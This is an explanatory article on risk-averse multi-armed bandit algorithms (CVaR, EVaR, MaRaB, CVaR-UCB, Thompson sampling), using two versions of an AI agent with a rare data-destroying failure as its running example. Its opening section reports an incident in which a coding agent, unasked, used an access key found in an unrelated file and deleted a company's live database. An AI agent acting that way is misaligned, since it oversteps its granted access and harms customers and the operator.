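# Risk-averse and conservative bandit algorithms when some outcomes are catastrophic

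## How adaptive experiments treat a rare, severe outcome

A multi-armed bandit algorithm runs an experiment and, as data come in, shifts traffic toward the option with the best average result. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the idea to medical trials that aimed to learn which treatment works while harming as few patients as possible. Websites now use it to pick headlines and advertisements, and sellers use it to set prices. The average is a sensible guide when all the outcomes are roughly the same size, but a much poorer one when an option very occasionally does enormous damage.

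AI agents with access to live computer systems can do damage of that kind. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent had hit a credential problem in a test environment, found an access key in an unrelated file and used it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that some PocketOS customers could not find records for people arriving to pick up cars. Railway, the company hosting the database, later recovered the data, as Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

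### Arms, rounds and regret

The name "bandit" comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines that look identical but pay out differently. In the basic model that Slivkins describes, an algorithm has a fixed set of options, called arms, and a fixed number of rounds, T. In each round it picks one arm and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's distribution. The distributions are unknown to the algorithm and stay the same throughout, and it observes only the reward from the arm it picked. For an AI product, an arm might be a version of the product, and a round might be one task sent to a version.

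Researchers score a bandit algorithm by its regret, the reward lost by not having used the best arm from the start. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(a) the average reward of arm a, then

regret = μ* × T − (the sum of μ(a) over the arms actually played).

This formula uses only average rewards, so two arms with the same average are equivalent under it, however different their worst outcomes. Slivkins says that the theory focuses less on features of the reward distributions other than their means.

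To keep regret low, an algorithm has to both explore (try arms it knows little about) and exploit (play the arm that looks best so far). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives a small example of how pure exploitation fails. One arm always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. If an algorithm tries each arm once and then always plays the one with the highest average so far, there is a one in four chance that the better arm gives 0 on its first try and is never played again.

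The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, avoids this by using an optimistic estimate of each arm's reward. A confidence bound is an upper or lower limit on an unknown quantity that holds with a stated probability, given the data so far. UCB tries each arm once, then always plays the arm with the highest total of its average reward so far and a margin of √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times that arm has been played. An arm can have the highest total because its average is high or because n is small, and it is worth playing in either case. Foster and Rakhlin show that, as long as the bounds hold, the regret in any one round cannot exceed the width of the chosen arm's confidence interval, which narrows each time that arm is played. Total regret therefore grows roughly with the square root of T, or only with the logarithm of T when the gap between the arms is fixed.

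Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores by random sampling. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over each arm's average reward, and updates it after every reward to form a posterior. In each round it draws one value at random from each arm's posterior and plays the arm with the highest draw. An arm that has been played only a few times has a wide posterior, so its draw is sometimes high enough for it to be played again. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) gives the same order of regret for Thompson sampling as for UCB.

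### Two versions of an agent

Suppose a company can send each task to one of two versions of an AI agent. Version A earns $1.00 on every task. Version B earns $1.10, but on each task it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying a customer's data, which costs the company $50,000. We call this outcome catastrophic because the loss is far larger than the usual gain from a task.

The catastrophe costs an average of $50,000 / 100,000 = $0.50 per task, so B's true average is about $0.60. A is the better arm by $0.40 a task, even for someone indifferent to risk. B would have the higher average only if it destroyed data less than once in 500,000 tasks, which is a fifth of its actual rate.

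An experiment can easily miss a rare catastrophe. If each task on B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one, the chance of seeing none in n tasks is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, which is about 61% for 50,000 tasks and about 5% for 300,000.

| Tasks on B | Chance of no catastrophe | B's observed average if there is none | B's observed average if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | $1.10 | −$3.90 |
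| 50,000 | 61% | $1.10 | $0.10 |
| 100,000 | 37% | $1.10 | $0.60 |
| 300,000 | 5% | $1.10 | $0.93 |
| 500,000 | 0.7% | $1.10 | $1.00 |

The observed average is correct across many repetitions of the experiment, but in any single short experiment it is usually 50 cents too high and far too low the rest of the time.

If UCB runs for 50,000 tasks, with rewards in dollars and the same margin as above, and no catastrophe occurs, A receives about 1,500 tasks and B about 48,500. B earns about $4,850 more than A would have earned on those 48,500 tasks, but the regret, which depends on the true averages, is about $19,400. More exploration would not have helped, because B already had 97% of the tasks. The algorithm stays on a bad arm because the catastrophe has not yet occurred, the reverse of Foster and Rakhlin's example, in which an unlucky draw makes the algorithm abandon a good arm.

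Over a million tasks, UCB finds the right answer. In about 99 runs out of 100, it favours B until the first catastrophe drags B's average below A's, then abandons B for good. That is a respectable performance as measured by regret, but the algorithm learns that B can destroy data only after B has destroyed a customer's data.

Thompson sampling depends heavily on the prior, and the designer's assumptions can determine how often it chooses B before the data are informative. If the designer models rewards as an average plus bell-shaped noise of about a dollar, the posterior for B closes in on $1.10 and the algorithm behaves much as UCB does. If the designer instead includes the catastrophe in the model, takes the dollar amounts as known, and starts by treating every catastrophe probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, a draw favours B only when the drawn probability is below 1 in 500,000.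 At the outset that happens in one round out of 500,000, so the algorithm would hardly ever try B. Under the same prior, it would also hardly ever try a perfectly safe version of B that earned $1.10.

### Underweighted tails and unseen tails

Two separate faults can lead an adaptive experiment to a dangerous arm, and they call for different remedies.

The objective may give too little weight to the tail (the rare, very bad outcomes). If the company in the example instead loses $5,000 when B destroys data, perhaps because the customer bears the rest, B's true average becomes $1.05 and B beats A. An algorithm that knew every probability exactly would still choose B, and one task in 100,000 would still destroy someone's data. A company that finds this unacceptable has been maximising the wrong thing, and more data won't fix that. It needs an objective that counts bad outcomes more heavily, such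 as one of the standard measures of risk.

The other possibility is that the data do not contain the tail at all. In the original example, with the $50,000 loss, the objective is sound because the plain average already ranks A above B. The algorithm goes wrong because, more often than not, 50,000 tasks on B include no catastrophe. Changing the objective does not help, because without a catastrophe every reward observed from B is $1.10. The average, the worst result, and the average of the worst 1% of results are then all $1.10, which is more than A's $1.00, so a risk-averse algorithm picks B just as a risk-neutral one does.

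Waiting for more data solves the problem only slowly. To be 95% confident that B's catastrophe rate is below the break-even rate of 1 in 500,000, a company would need to see about 1.5 million tasks without a single catastrophe. B as described would almost certainly fail that test, as it should, but the company would find out by running B on real customers.

### The noise assumption behind the guarantees

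Confidence bounds are supposed to protect against unrepresentative samples, but UCB's margin did not protect the company here because the size of the margin depends on an assumption about how widely rewards can vary. Slivkins assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Foster and Rakhlin remark that their bandit results extend to sub-Gaussian rewards "at the cost of constants", but for B the constant is large because the rare outcome is so severe.

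Sub-Gaussian noise is random variation whose extremes are no more likely than those of a normal distribution of a stated width. Marchal and Arbel (2017), in *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions*, give the exact condition. A reward X with average μ is sub-Gaussian with width σ if

E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real number λ,

where E denotes the average over all outcomes. The exponential on the left magnifies large deviations, and the expression on the right is what a normal distribution with standard deviation σ would give. It follows that the chance of a deviation beyond ε in a given direction is at most exp(−ε²/2σ²). Bandit theory usually takes σ to be about 1.

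Any reward with a finite range satisfies the condition for some σ, so B does qualify. The question is how large its σ has to be. For a variable that takes the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, Kearns and Saul found the answer in 1998:

σ² = (1 − 2p) / (2 ln((1 − p)/p)).

With p = 1/100,000, the logarithm is about 11.51, so σ² ≈ 0.0434 and σ ≈ 0.208. B's outcomes are about $50,000 apart instead of 1, and σ scales with that distance, so B's σ is about 0.208 × $50,000, or roughly $10,400. A designer who knew the $50,000 range but not p would have to use $25,000. *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) notes that the Kearns–Saul coefficient is the smallest for which the inequality holds, so a sharper analysis cannot lower the $10,400 figure.

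The width of $10,400 is much larger than B's ordinary standard deviation of $158 because it has to account for the $50,000 loss. That loss lies more than 300 standard deviations from the average, so under a normal distribution with that spread it would essentially never happen. With a width of $10,400, the loss is 4.8 widths from the average, and the tail bound exp(−4.8²/2) is about 1 in 100,000, which is the actual rate of the loss under B.

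Making the agent safer barely changes this. If B destroyed data once in 10 million tasks, a hundred times more rarely, its average would rise to about $1.095 and it would be the better arm. But its width σ would fall only to about $8,800, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the failure probability. σ stays large because the worst loss is large, and a company would have to cap that loss to bring σ near 1.

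The number of tasks a guarantee requires grows with the square of σ. Under the sub-Gaussian bound, estimating an arm's average to within $0.40 (the gap between A and B) with 95% confidence requires 46 tasks when σ is 1 and about 5 billion with B's true σ. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, lowers this pessimistic figure to about 1.5 million. But B would cause around 15 catastrophes in that many tasks, and the company would have to know the variance beforehand. It could not estimate the variance from a record without catastrophes, because B's rewards do not vary until the first one.

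Giving UCB the right σ would not make it careful either. If its margin were multiplied by 10,400 for both arms, the margin would still be about $300 after 25,000 tasks on each. That far exceeds both the ten-cent difference between the arms and the $2 by which one catastrophe would lower B's average at that point. UCB would therefore keep splitting traffic about evenly, and would keep sending tasks to B even after a customer's data had been lost. UCB treats uncertainty about an arm as a reason to play it, so an algorithm meant to hold back when uncertain has to use the lower confidence bound instead.

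## Ways to measure the risk of an outcome

A risk measure turns an arm's whole distribution of rewards into one number, which an algorithm can maximise instead of the average. We assume for now that the company knows both distributions exactly, so only the choice of measure matters. We apply the measures to rewards, so a higher score is better, although many papers apply them to losses, where a lower score is better.

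Safer B is a variant of Version B that also earns $1.10 and risks a $50,000 loss, but the probability of the loss is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000. Its average is $1.05, so it beats A's $1.00 on the ordinary criterion.

### Mean-variance and value at risk

The oldest of these measures comes from Harry Markowitz's work of 1952. Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan (2022), in *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*, give it as

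mean-variance = γμ − σ²,

where μ is the average reward, σ² is the variance (the average squared distance from μ), and γ is the risk tolerance. A large γ makes the measure behave like the plain average, and γ = 0 leaves only the variance.

B has a variance of about 25,000, so with γ = 1 it scores about −25,000 against A's 1. Safer B scores about −2,500, and would beat A only if γ were above 50,000. These scores favour the cautious choice, but variance penalises unexpected gains as heavily as unexpected losses. Suppose A also had a 1 in 100,000 chance on each task of winning a $50,000 contract. Its average would rise to $1.50 and its mean-variance score would fall to about −25,000, although it would never do worse than before.

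*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives a smaller example with four equally likely outcomes. One robot controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in these outcomes, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second, so a robot minimising that sum would choose the second.

Value at risk looks only at the bad end of the distribution:

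VaR at tail fraction q = the smallest x for which P(reward ≤ x) ≥ q.

Value at risk at q = 5% is roughly the reward that 95% of tasks match or exceed. It is $1.00 for A and $1.10 for B, because the catastrophe accounts for only 1 in 5,000 of the worst 5% of tasks. B's value would still be $1.10 if the loss were $50 million. A company choosing by this measure therefore picks B, even though A has the higher average reward. The measure would reflect the catastrophe only if q were no larger than 1 in 100,000.

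Value at risk has the same fault when the probabilities are larger. In another of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, value at risk at 30% ranks an option with a 20% chance of costing 10 billion as less risky than one that never costs more than 3, because the 30% cut-off is 1.99 for the first option and 2 for the second.

### Coherence

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have, and calls a measure with all four coherent. Majumdar and Pavone explain these properties through an imaginary agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover possible losses, where the size of the deposit is the measured risk.

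- Monotonicity: if one robot's loss is never larger than another's, whatever happens, its deposit is no larger either.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of $10 raises the deposit by exactly $10.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is at most the sum of their separate deposits.

Mean-variance fails monotonicity, as the two controllers showed. Value at risk satisfies every property except subadditivity, and B shows why this matters. At the 5% level, the deposit for one task on B is −$1.10, so the owner could withdraw money. For 10,000 tasks, these separate deposits add up to −$11,000. But the chance of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 tasks is 9.5%. Because this exceeds 5%, the deposit for the whole batch has to cover a catastrophe, which raises it to about +$39,000. A company using value at risk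 could therefore approve B for each task but reject the batch.

The discussion paper *Subadditivity re–examined* finds value at risk subadditive in most practical applications, and argues that coherence alone is no reason to adopt a more complicated measure. That may well be fair for the portfolios a bank usually holds, but it offers little reassurance when an arm's entire risk is one rare, enormous loss. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee nevertheless replaced value at risk with conditional value at risk in its market risk guidelines.

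### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst fraction q of outcomes. Value at risk is the cutoff for that fraction. CVaR is a coherent risk measure. It equals the mean reward at q = 100% and approaches the worst possible outcome as q shrinks towards zero.

With a continuous distribution, CVaR is simply the average of the rewards at or below the value at risk. That shortcut breaks down for B. Every reward from B is at or below $1.10, so the shortcut would return the overall average of $0.60. The formula in Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* avoids the problem. Written for rewards, it is

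CVaR at q = the maximum over c of { c − (1/q) × E[max(c − X, 0)] },

where X is the reward and E denotes the average. The formula sets a threshold c, finds how far rewards fall short of it on average, multiplies that shortfall by 1/q and subtracts the result from c. The threshold that gives the highest value is the value at risk, so one calculation yields both measures.

For B at q = 5%, 1/q is 20. As long as c is no higher than $1.10, only the catastrophe falls short, by c + 50,000, with probability 1 in 100,000. The expression is then

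c − 20 × (c + 50,000) / 100,000 = 0.9998c − 10,

which rises with c. Above $1.10, every ordinary task falls short as well, and the expression drops by about $19 for each extra dollar of c. Four thresholds show the peak:

| Threshold c | Value of the expression |
|---|---|
| $0 | −$10.00 |
| $1.00 | −$9.00 |
| $1.10 | −$8.90 |
| $1.20 | −$10.80 |

B's CVaR at 5% is therefore −$8.90, far worse than A's, which is $1.00 because A never varies. Safer B's CVaR is $0.10. The two criteria rank A and safer B differently, since safer B's average is five cents a task higher than A's but its CVaR at 5% is ninety cents lower.

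### How much weight a catastrophe can gain

The arithmetic also shows how CVaR gets its caution, and where the caution stops. In B's plain average, the catastrophe costs 50 cents a task. In its CVaR at 5% it costs $10, exactly 20 times as much. This factor of 1/q is the most that CVaR can ever apply. Ahmadipour and Garivier (2025), in *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits*, state the general form: CVaR is the worst average obtainable by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, provided that no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q. (Majumdar and Pavone note that every coherent measure is a worst-case average of this sort, over some set of alternative distributions.)

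For an arm whose only serious risk is one rare catastrophe, maximising CVaR at 5% therefore amounts to maximising the ordinary average with the loss priced at $1 million instead of $50,000. B would still beat A on CVaR at 5% if it destroyed data less than once in 10 million tasks, compared with once in 500,000 for the plain average. That limit is 20 times stricter, but q = 5% is not strict enough for a company that regards a catastrophe as a thousand times worse than its bookkeeping suggests.

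CVaR also does not measure how good the better outcomes are. If A earned $5 instead of $1 on half its tasks, its CVaR at 5% would still be $1.00.

### The entropic measures

The entropic risk measure has no fixed cap. For rewards it is

entropic score = −(1/z) × ln E[exp(−zX)],

where z, the risk aversion, is a number per dollar. The exponential makes each outcome count in proportion to exp(−zX), so the weight on a loss grows with its size. Insurers know the same formula as the exponential premium principle, as Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017) note in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*.

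The results depend heavily on z. B scores $0.45 when z is 1/100,000, −$13.63 when z is 1/10,000, and about −$38,500 when z is 1/1,000. It is not obvious which z reflects a company's actual preferences. The measure is also not coherent, because doubling all the losses can far more than double the score, which violates positive homogeneity. This may be an advantage for catastrophes, since losing 1,000 customers' data at once is arguably more than 1,000 times as bad as losing one customer's. A positively homogeneous measure can't reflect that view when losses are in dollars.

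Entropic value at risk, or EVaR, replaces z with a tail fraction:

EVaR at q = the maximum over z > 0 of { −(1/z) × ( ln E[exp(−zX)] + ln(1/q) ) }.

EVaR is coherent, and Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler show that it is always at least as pessimistic as CVaR at the same q. Like CVaR, it is a worst-case average over altered probabilities. Ahmadipour and Garivier explain that EVaR limits relative entropy, the average logarithm of the ratio between the altered and the true probabilities, to at most ln(1/q). The entropic risk measure penalizes relative entropy instead of limiting it.

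This change has a large effect on B. At q = 5% the limit is about 3.0, and because of the logarithm, a rare event can be made far more likely without exceeding it. The catastrophe's probability can rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 31%, a factor of 31,000, whereas CVaR allows a factor of 20. B's EVaR at 5% is about −$15,700, and making the catastrophe ten times rarer improves it only to about −$12,900. B would beat A only if the catastrophe's probability were a decimal with about 650,000 zeros after the point. In practice, EVaR at 5% rules out any arm that offers an extra ten cents at any conceivable risk of losing $50,000.

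| Measure | A | B | Safer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $1.00 | $0.60 | $1.05 |
| Mean-variance, γ = 1 | 1 | −25,000 | −2,500 |
| Value at risk, 5% | $1.00 | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| CVaR, 5% | $1.00 | −$8.90 | $0.10 |
| Entropic, z = 1/10,000 | $1.00 | −$13.63 | −$0.37 |
| EVaR, 5% | $1.00 | −$15,700 | −$12,900 |

EVaR does have technical advantages. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2019), in *Portfolio optimization with entropic value-at-risk*, point out that for continuous distributions, EVaR, unlike CVaR, responds to every improvement in the outcomes. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) treats both EVaR and CVaR as coherent measures suitable for robots. But robots whose costs vary within a moderate range pose a less severe problem than an agent that can delete a database.

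### Whether to be risk-averse at all

Value at risk is the only measure in the table that does not rule out the original B. Even the plain average rules it out. Safer B is harder to judge because it earns more on average but destroys a customer's data once in a million tasks.

Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that the right attitude to risk depends on whom an AI system acts for. Thoma imagines a rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but many thoughtful people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma doesn't consider that irrational or immoral. An AI agent that acts for an individual user should be able to show the same caution. When the designer doesn't know how cautious a user is, Thoma finds it attractive to adopt the most risk-averse of the reasonable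 attitudes, since the designer is gambling with someone else's interests.

Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* similarly distinguishes an agent that acts as its user's proxy from one that is more like an off-the-shelf tool. It adds that developers have moral duties of their own.

For a large operator, substantial risk aversion in each choice looks indefensible. Thoma calculates that if the rescue centre faces its choice 100 times, always gambling saves 150 people on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the cautious policy. Similarly, over 10 million tasks, safer B earns about $500,000 more than A on average and has only about a 0.35% chance of earning less. Even CVaR favours B if the company applies it to the total, because the worst 5% of such runs average about $1.01 a task, just above what A earns.

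On this view, a company that thinks it needs a risk measure has probably just put the wrong prices on its outcomes. If it bears only $5,000 of the $50,000 loss, as in the earlier variant, the remedy is to count the full $50,000 as its own loss.

That is a strong argument, but it depends on the catastrophes being independent, which Thoma explicitly assumes. Failures of an AI product often have a common cause, because every customer runs the same model. Suppose safer B instead has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that destroys 1,000 customers' data over the 10 million tasks, and is otherwise harmless. The average is still $1.05, but the 5% CVaR of the total falls from $1.01 to $0.10 per task, the same as for a single task.

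The argument also adds up gains and losses from the operator's point of view. About ten customers lose their data under safer B, and none of them can average that loss over a million tasks as the operator can. Full compensation would resolve this objection if the company pays it and money can make up for the loss. Otherwise, the total doesn't show who bears the losses and who gets the extra ten cents. Thoma notes that, under standard expected-utility reasoning, harming one person for certain is no different from tossing a fair coin to decide which of two people is harmed.

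Some losses, such as a death or the destruction of an irreplaceable archive, have no agreed price. Majumdar and Pavone assume that all costs are monetary, and without a dollar figure neither CVaR nor the average is defined. A company facing such a loss does better to keep the harm out of the reward and limit its probability directly. The case for risk neutrality also depends on the operator surviving long enough for gains and losses to average out, which a large enough loss would prevent.

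Risk neutrality with accurate prices is a good rule for losses that are independent, compensated and small relative to the operator's resources. A deleted log file might meet these conditions, but a flaw that wipes many customers' databases in one night does not.

### Choosing the tail fraction

A company that settles on CVaR still has to pick q, and nothing in the theory picks it. Coherence holds at every value. Majumdar and Pavone leave the question open, suggesting that designers might infer a measure from how people judge risks in the application at hand. The consequences for B are large:

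| q | Most weight a catastrophe can gain | B's CVaR | Safer B's CVaR | Catastrophe rate at which B matches A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the average) | 1 | $0.60 | $1.05 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5% | 20 | −$8.90 | $0.10 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 100 | −$48.90 | −$3.90 | 1 in 50 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | −$498.91 | −$48.90 | 1 in 500 million |

The familiar 5% suits rare catastrophes poorly, because 4,999 out of every 5,000 outcomes in B's worst 5% are ordinary tasks that earned $1.10. It might be more useful to choose q by working backwards from the weight. A company that would pay $5 million to prevent a loss it books at $50,000 is weighting that loss by a factor of 100, which corresponds to q = 1%. The company must also decide whether q applies to a task, a day or a year, because with q = 5%, safer B fails on one task but passes over 10 million independent tasks.

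Estimating CVaR also takes more data when q is smaller. In the bounds that Tan and colleagues collect, the number of observations needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/q². Compared with q = 100%, that means 400 times as many observations at q = 5%, and 10 billion times as many at q = 1 in 100,000, where B's worst tail would contain only catastrophes.

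## Bandit algorithms that maximise CVaR

CVaR ranks A above B once B's outcomes are known, but a bandit algorithm has to learn them by playing B. Most algorithms that maximise CVaR start from UCB or Thompson sampling and put an estimate of CVaR where the average used to be. Researchers usually score them by CVaR regret, which Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, define as

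CVaR regret = the sum over all rounds of (the highest CVaR of any arm − the CVaR of the arm played).

At q = 5%, A's CVaR is $1.00 and B's is −$8.90. Every task sent to B therefore adds $9.90 to the CVaR regret, whether or not that task destroys anything. The choice between ordinary regret and CVaR regret matters more for the safer version of B, which is the right arm under ordinary regret but adds 90 cents per task to CVaR regret.

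CVaR regret can differ widely from the CVaR of the outcomes an experiment actually produces. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) presents a method intended to keep the CVaR of the whole sequence of realised losses below a target. A company could meet a strict-looking target of this kind and still lose five customers' databases. If five tasks out of 100 million destroy data and the rest earn at least $1.00, the worst 5% of tasks still earn about $0.95 on average.

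Learning gets harder as q shrinks. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) proves that for any algorithm there is some problem with K arms and rewards between 0 and 1 on which the expected CVaR regret over T rounds is at least a constant times √((K − 1)T/q). This lower bound is about 4.5 times as large at q = 5% as at q = 100%, where CVaR is the plain average.

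A more basic difficulty in the running example is that B's estimated CVaR is $1.10 until the first catastrophe, whatever q is. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they account for outcomes that have not yet occurred.

### MaRaB and the lower confidence bound

Galichet, Sebag and Teytaud (2013), in *Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety*, designed MaRaB, the multi-armed risk-aware bandit, for energy management, where a bad experiment can leave an operator buying extra power at a huge loss. In round t, for an arm that has had n plays, it works as follows:

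1. Average the lowest qn rewards from the arm, rounding qn up to a whole number. This is the estimated CVaR.
2. Subtract a margin of C√(ln(qt)/(qn)), with qt and qn both rounded up. C is a constant that the designer sets.
3. Play the arm with the highest result.

MaRaB subtracts its margin instead of adding it as UCB does, so between two arms with equal estimates it plays the one it has played more. Galichet and colleagues concede that an arm with poor early rewards may never be played again. Their proof covers only MIN, the limiting case of MaRaB as q approaches 0 with C = 0. MIN plays the arm whose worst reward so far is highest. Its ordinary regret grows with the logarithm of T if the arm with the best average also has the best minimum, which holds for A and B but not for A and safer B. The bound is also inversely proportional to how often near-worst rewards occur, so it is very loose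 when the worst case is as rare as B's.

A test of MaRaB simulated a battery that has to meet an uncertain demand for power. The 20 arms were preset strategies for charging and discharging, and each run lasted 2,000 rounds. A well-tuned UCB had the lowest regret. MaRaB's regret was slightly higher, but its worst rewards were slightly better, and the value of C made little difference. This is a respectable result for moderate risks, but the simulation drew each strategy's rewards from only 117 recorded outcomes. Even the rarest outcome therefore turned up about once in 117 plays, while B's catastrophe is about 850 times rarer.

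The margin matters a great deal for A and B. MaRaB is designed for rewards between 0 and 1, so the company has to rescale by its $50,000 range, and the value C = 0.001 from the artificial tests becomes about $50. Suppose q = 5% and MaRaB tries each version once. B looks better, so MaRaB gives it every task from then on. If B destroys data on task 100,000, its estimated CVaR falls to −$8.90 and the margin subtracts another $2. But A has had only one task, so its margin is about $146 and its score is about −$145, and MaRaB stays with B. In roughly nine runs out of ten, it never switches away from B, however many catastrophes follow. With C = 0, it would have stopped using B permanently after the first catastrophe.

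If the company instead loads A's record of 100,000 past tasks, the same margin counts against B. A scores about −$1 and B, after a single try, scores about −$145, so MaRaB never plays B again. A lower confidence bound favours whichever arm has the longer record, and it protects customers only when that arm is the safe one. An established product is often safe, so loading its record is a sensible way to use MaRaB, although MaRaB would also reject B if B were perfectly safe.

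### CVaR-UCB and the optimistic distribution

CVaR-UCB, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues proposed, takes the opposite approach and gives each arm the benefit of the doubt. It adjusts the arm's whole distribution before computing the CVaR. Let F(x) be the share of an arm's rewards that are at or below x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that the true F is nowhere more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) below the observed one after n plays. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, write the optimistic version as

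optimistic F(x) = max(observed F(x) − c/√n, 0), for every x below the highest possible reward.

CVaR-UCB adjusts each arm's distribution by moving a probability of c/√n from the worst outcomes to the best possible one. It then plays the arm whose adjusted distribution has the highest CVaR.

Keramati and colleagues used the idea in reinforcement learning, where an agent makes a series of linked decisions. In simulations of machine replacement, type 1 diabetes and HIV treatment, their algorithm found policies with a good CVaR much faster than simpler exploration methods did. They recommend it for settings where some outcomes are "undesirable but not catastrophic".

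B shows why they set that limit. With δ = 5%, c is about 1.2, so after 100,000 tasks the adjustment removes the worst 0.39% of outcomes, nearly 400 times B's catastrophe rate. The optimistic distribution therefore excludes any catastrophe in the data, and B's estimate stays at $1.10 for every q. The adjustment falls below 1 in 100,000 only after about 15 billion tasks on B, by which time B would have destroyed about 150,000 customers' data. In an experiment of 100 million tasks, CVaR-UCB would send nearly all of them to B.

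The regret guarantee is correct but too loose to be useful at this scale. Baudry and colleagues give the regret of such algorithms as proportional to ln T/(q²Δ), where Δ is the gap in CVaR after rescaling rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The $9.90 gap becomes about 0.0002, so the guarantee allows on the order of 200 billion tasks on B.

Wang and colleagues obtain a better dependence on q with Bernstein-UCB, whose margin is based on how rare shortfalls below the worst-q cutoff are. Bernstein-UCB matches their floor up to logarithmic factors for any rewards in a known range. For A and B, the margin is still about $210 when each version has had 50 million tasks, far above the $9.90 gap. Over 100 million tasks, B would receive about 48 million.

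Researchers have disagreed about Brown-UCB, another algorithm from Tamkin's group. Baudry and colleagues argue that its derivation uses an inequality for losses when it should use one for rewards, which makes the margin too narrow. Wang and colleagues consider it sound when rewards are continuous. In either case, its guarantee doesn't cover B, whose reward takes only two values.

### Thompson sampling for CVaR

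Baudry and colleagues propose two versions of Thompson sampling, which require different knowledge from the designer.

M-CVTS (multinomial CVaR Thompson sampling) needs a list of every reward each arm can give. It starts with a uniform prior over the probabilities of those rewards and updates it after each reward. In each round, it samples one set of probabilities for each arm, computes the arm's CVaR under them, and plays the arm with the highest CVaR.

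B-CVTS (B for bounded) needs only an upper limit on each arm's reward. For each arm, it adds this limit to the list of past rewards and gives every item a random weight, with the weights summing to one. It then computes the CVaR of each weighted list and plays the arm with the highest value. The random weights sometimes reduce the influence of an arm's bad results, which can lead the algorithm to try that arm again.

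The main test concerned when to plant maize. The DSSAT crop simulator modelled four planting dates on shallow, sandy, rain-fed soil, conditions like those of many small farms in sub-Saharan Africa. Planting on day 87 of the year gave the best average yield, 3,629 kg per hectare against 3,586 for day 102. But in the worst 5% of seasons, day 102 averaged 538 kg and day 87 only 287, a difference that matters to a family living on its own harvest. The table gives the CVaR regret after 10,000 planting decisions, in tonnes per hectare, averaged over 1,040 runs. U-UCB is a simpler method that adds a margin directly to the estimated CVaR.

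| q | U-UCB | CVaR-UCB | B-CVTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,128 | 760 | 192 |
| 20% | 4,867 | 1,024 | 202 |
| 80% | 1,411 | 888 | 287 |

B-CVTS performs much better than U-UCB. At q = 5%, U-UCB lost nearly as much as picking dates at random, which would lose about 3,200 tonnes, so it had learned almost nothing. If the dates had been played about equally often, its confidence margin at that point would have been about 12 tonnes per hectare, more than the 10 that experts considered the highest possible yield.

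M-CVTS did similarly well on artificial problems. In one with five arms, 10,000 rounds and q = 10%, its regret was 35, against 236 for CVaR-UCB and 549 for U-UCB. Baudry and colleagues acknowledge that M-CVTS had the advantage of being given the full list of rewards. *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (2026) extended this kind of method to other risk measures and to rewards without a fixed range.

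Bad harvests are common enough to learn from, since about 500 of every 10,000 decisions lead to outcomes in the worst 5%. With B, the result depends on what the company knows in advance.

Suppose the company lists B's possible rewards as $1.10 and −$50,000, and A's only reward as $1.00. M-CVTS then plays B only when it draws a catastrophe probability below 1 in 10 million, the rate at which B would match A on CVaR. At first this happens in one round out of 10 million, and each task B completes without a catastrophe makes it slightly more likely. Over 100 million tasks, B receives about 18,000 on average and has about an 18% chance of destroying any data. A perfectly safe B would still receive only about 22,000 tasks, so the company would forgo nearly all of the extra $10 million it could have earned by using B. If the company left the −$50,000 off the list, M-CVTS would play B every time.

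B-CVTS starts with no information that a loss is possible, so it plays B on every task until the first catastrophe, which takes 100,000 tasks on average. The loss then enters the collection, but its random weight is still below 1 in 10 million about 1% of the time, so B-CVTS keeps sending B roughly one task in a hundred. A second catastrophe cuts that to about one in 5,000. Over 100 million tasks, B receives around 230,000 and causes a little over two catastrophes.

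### Choosing an arm after a trial

Some companies prefer to run a trial and then commit to one version. Researchers call this best-arm identification, and they score an algorithm only on how often it picks the right arm and how many plays it needs. What happens to customers during the trial does not affect the score.

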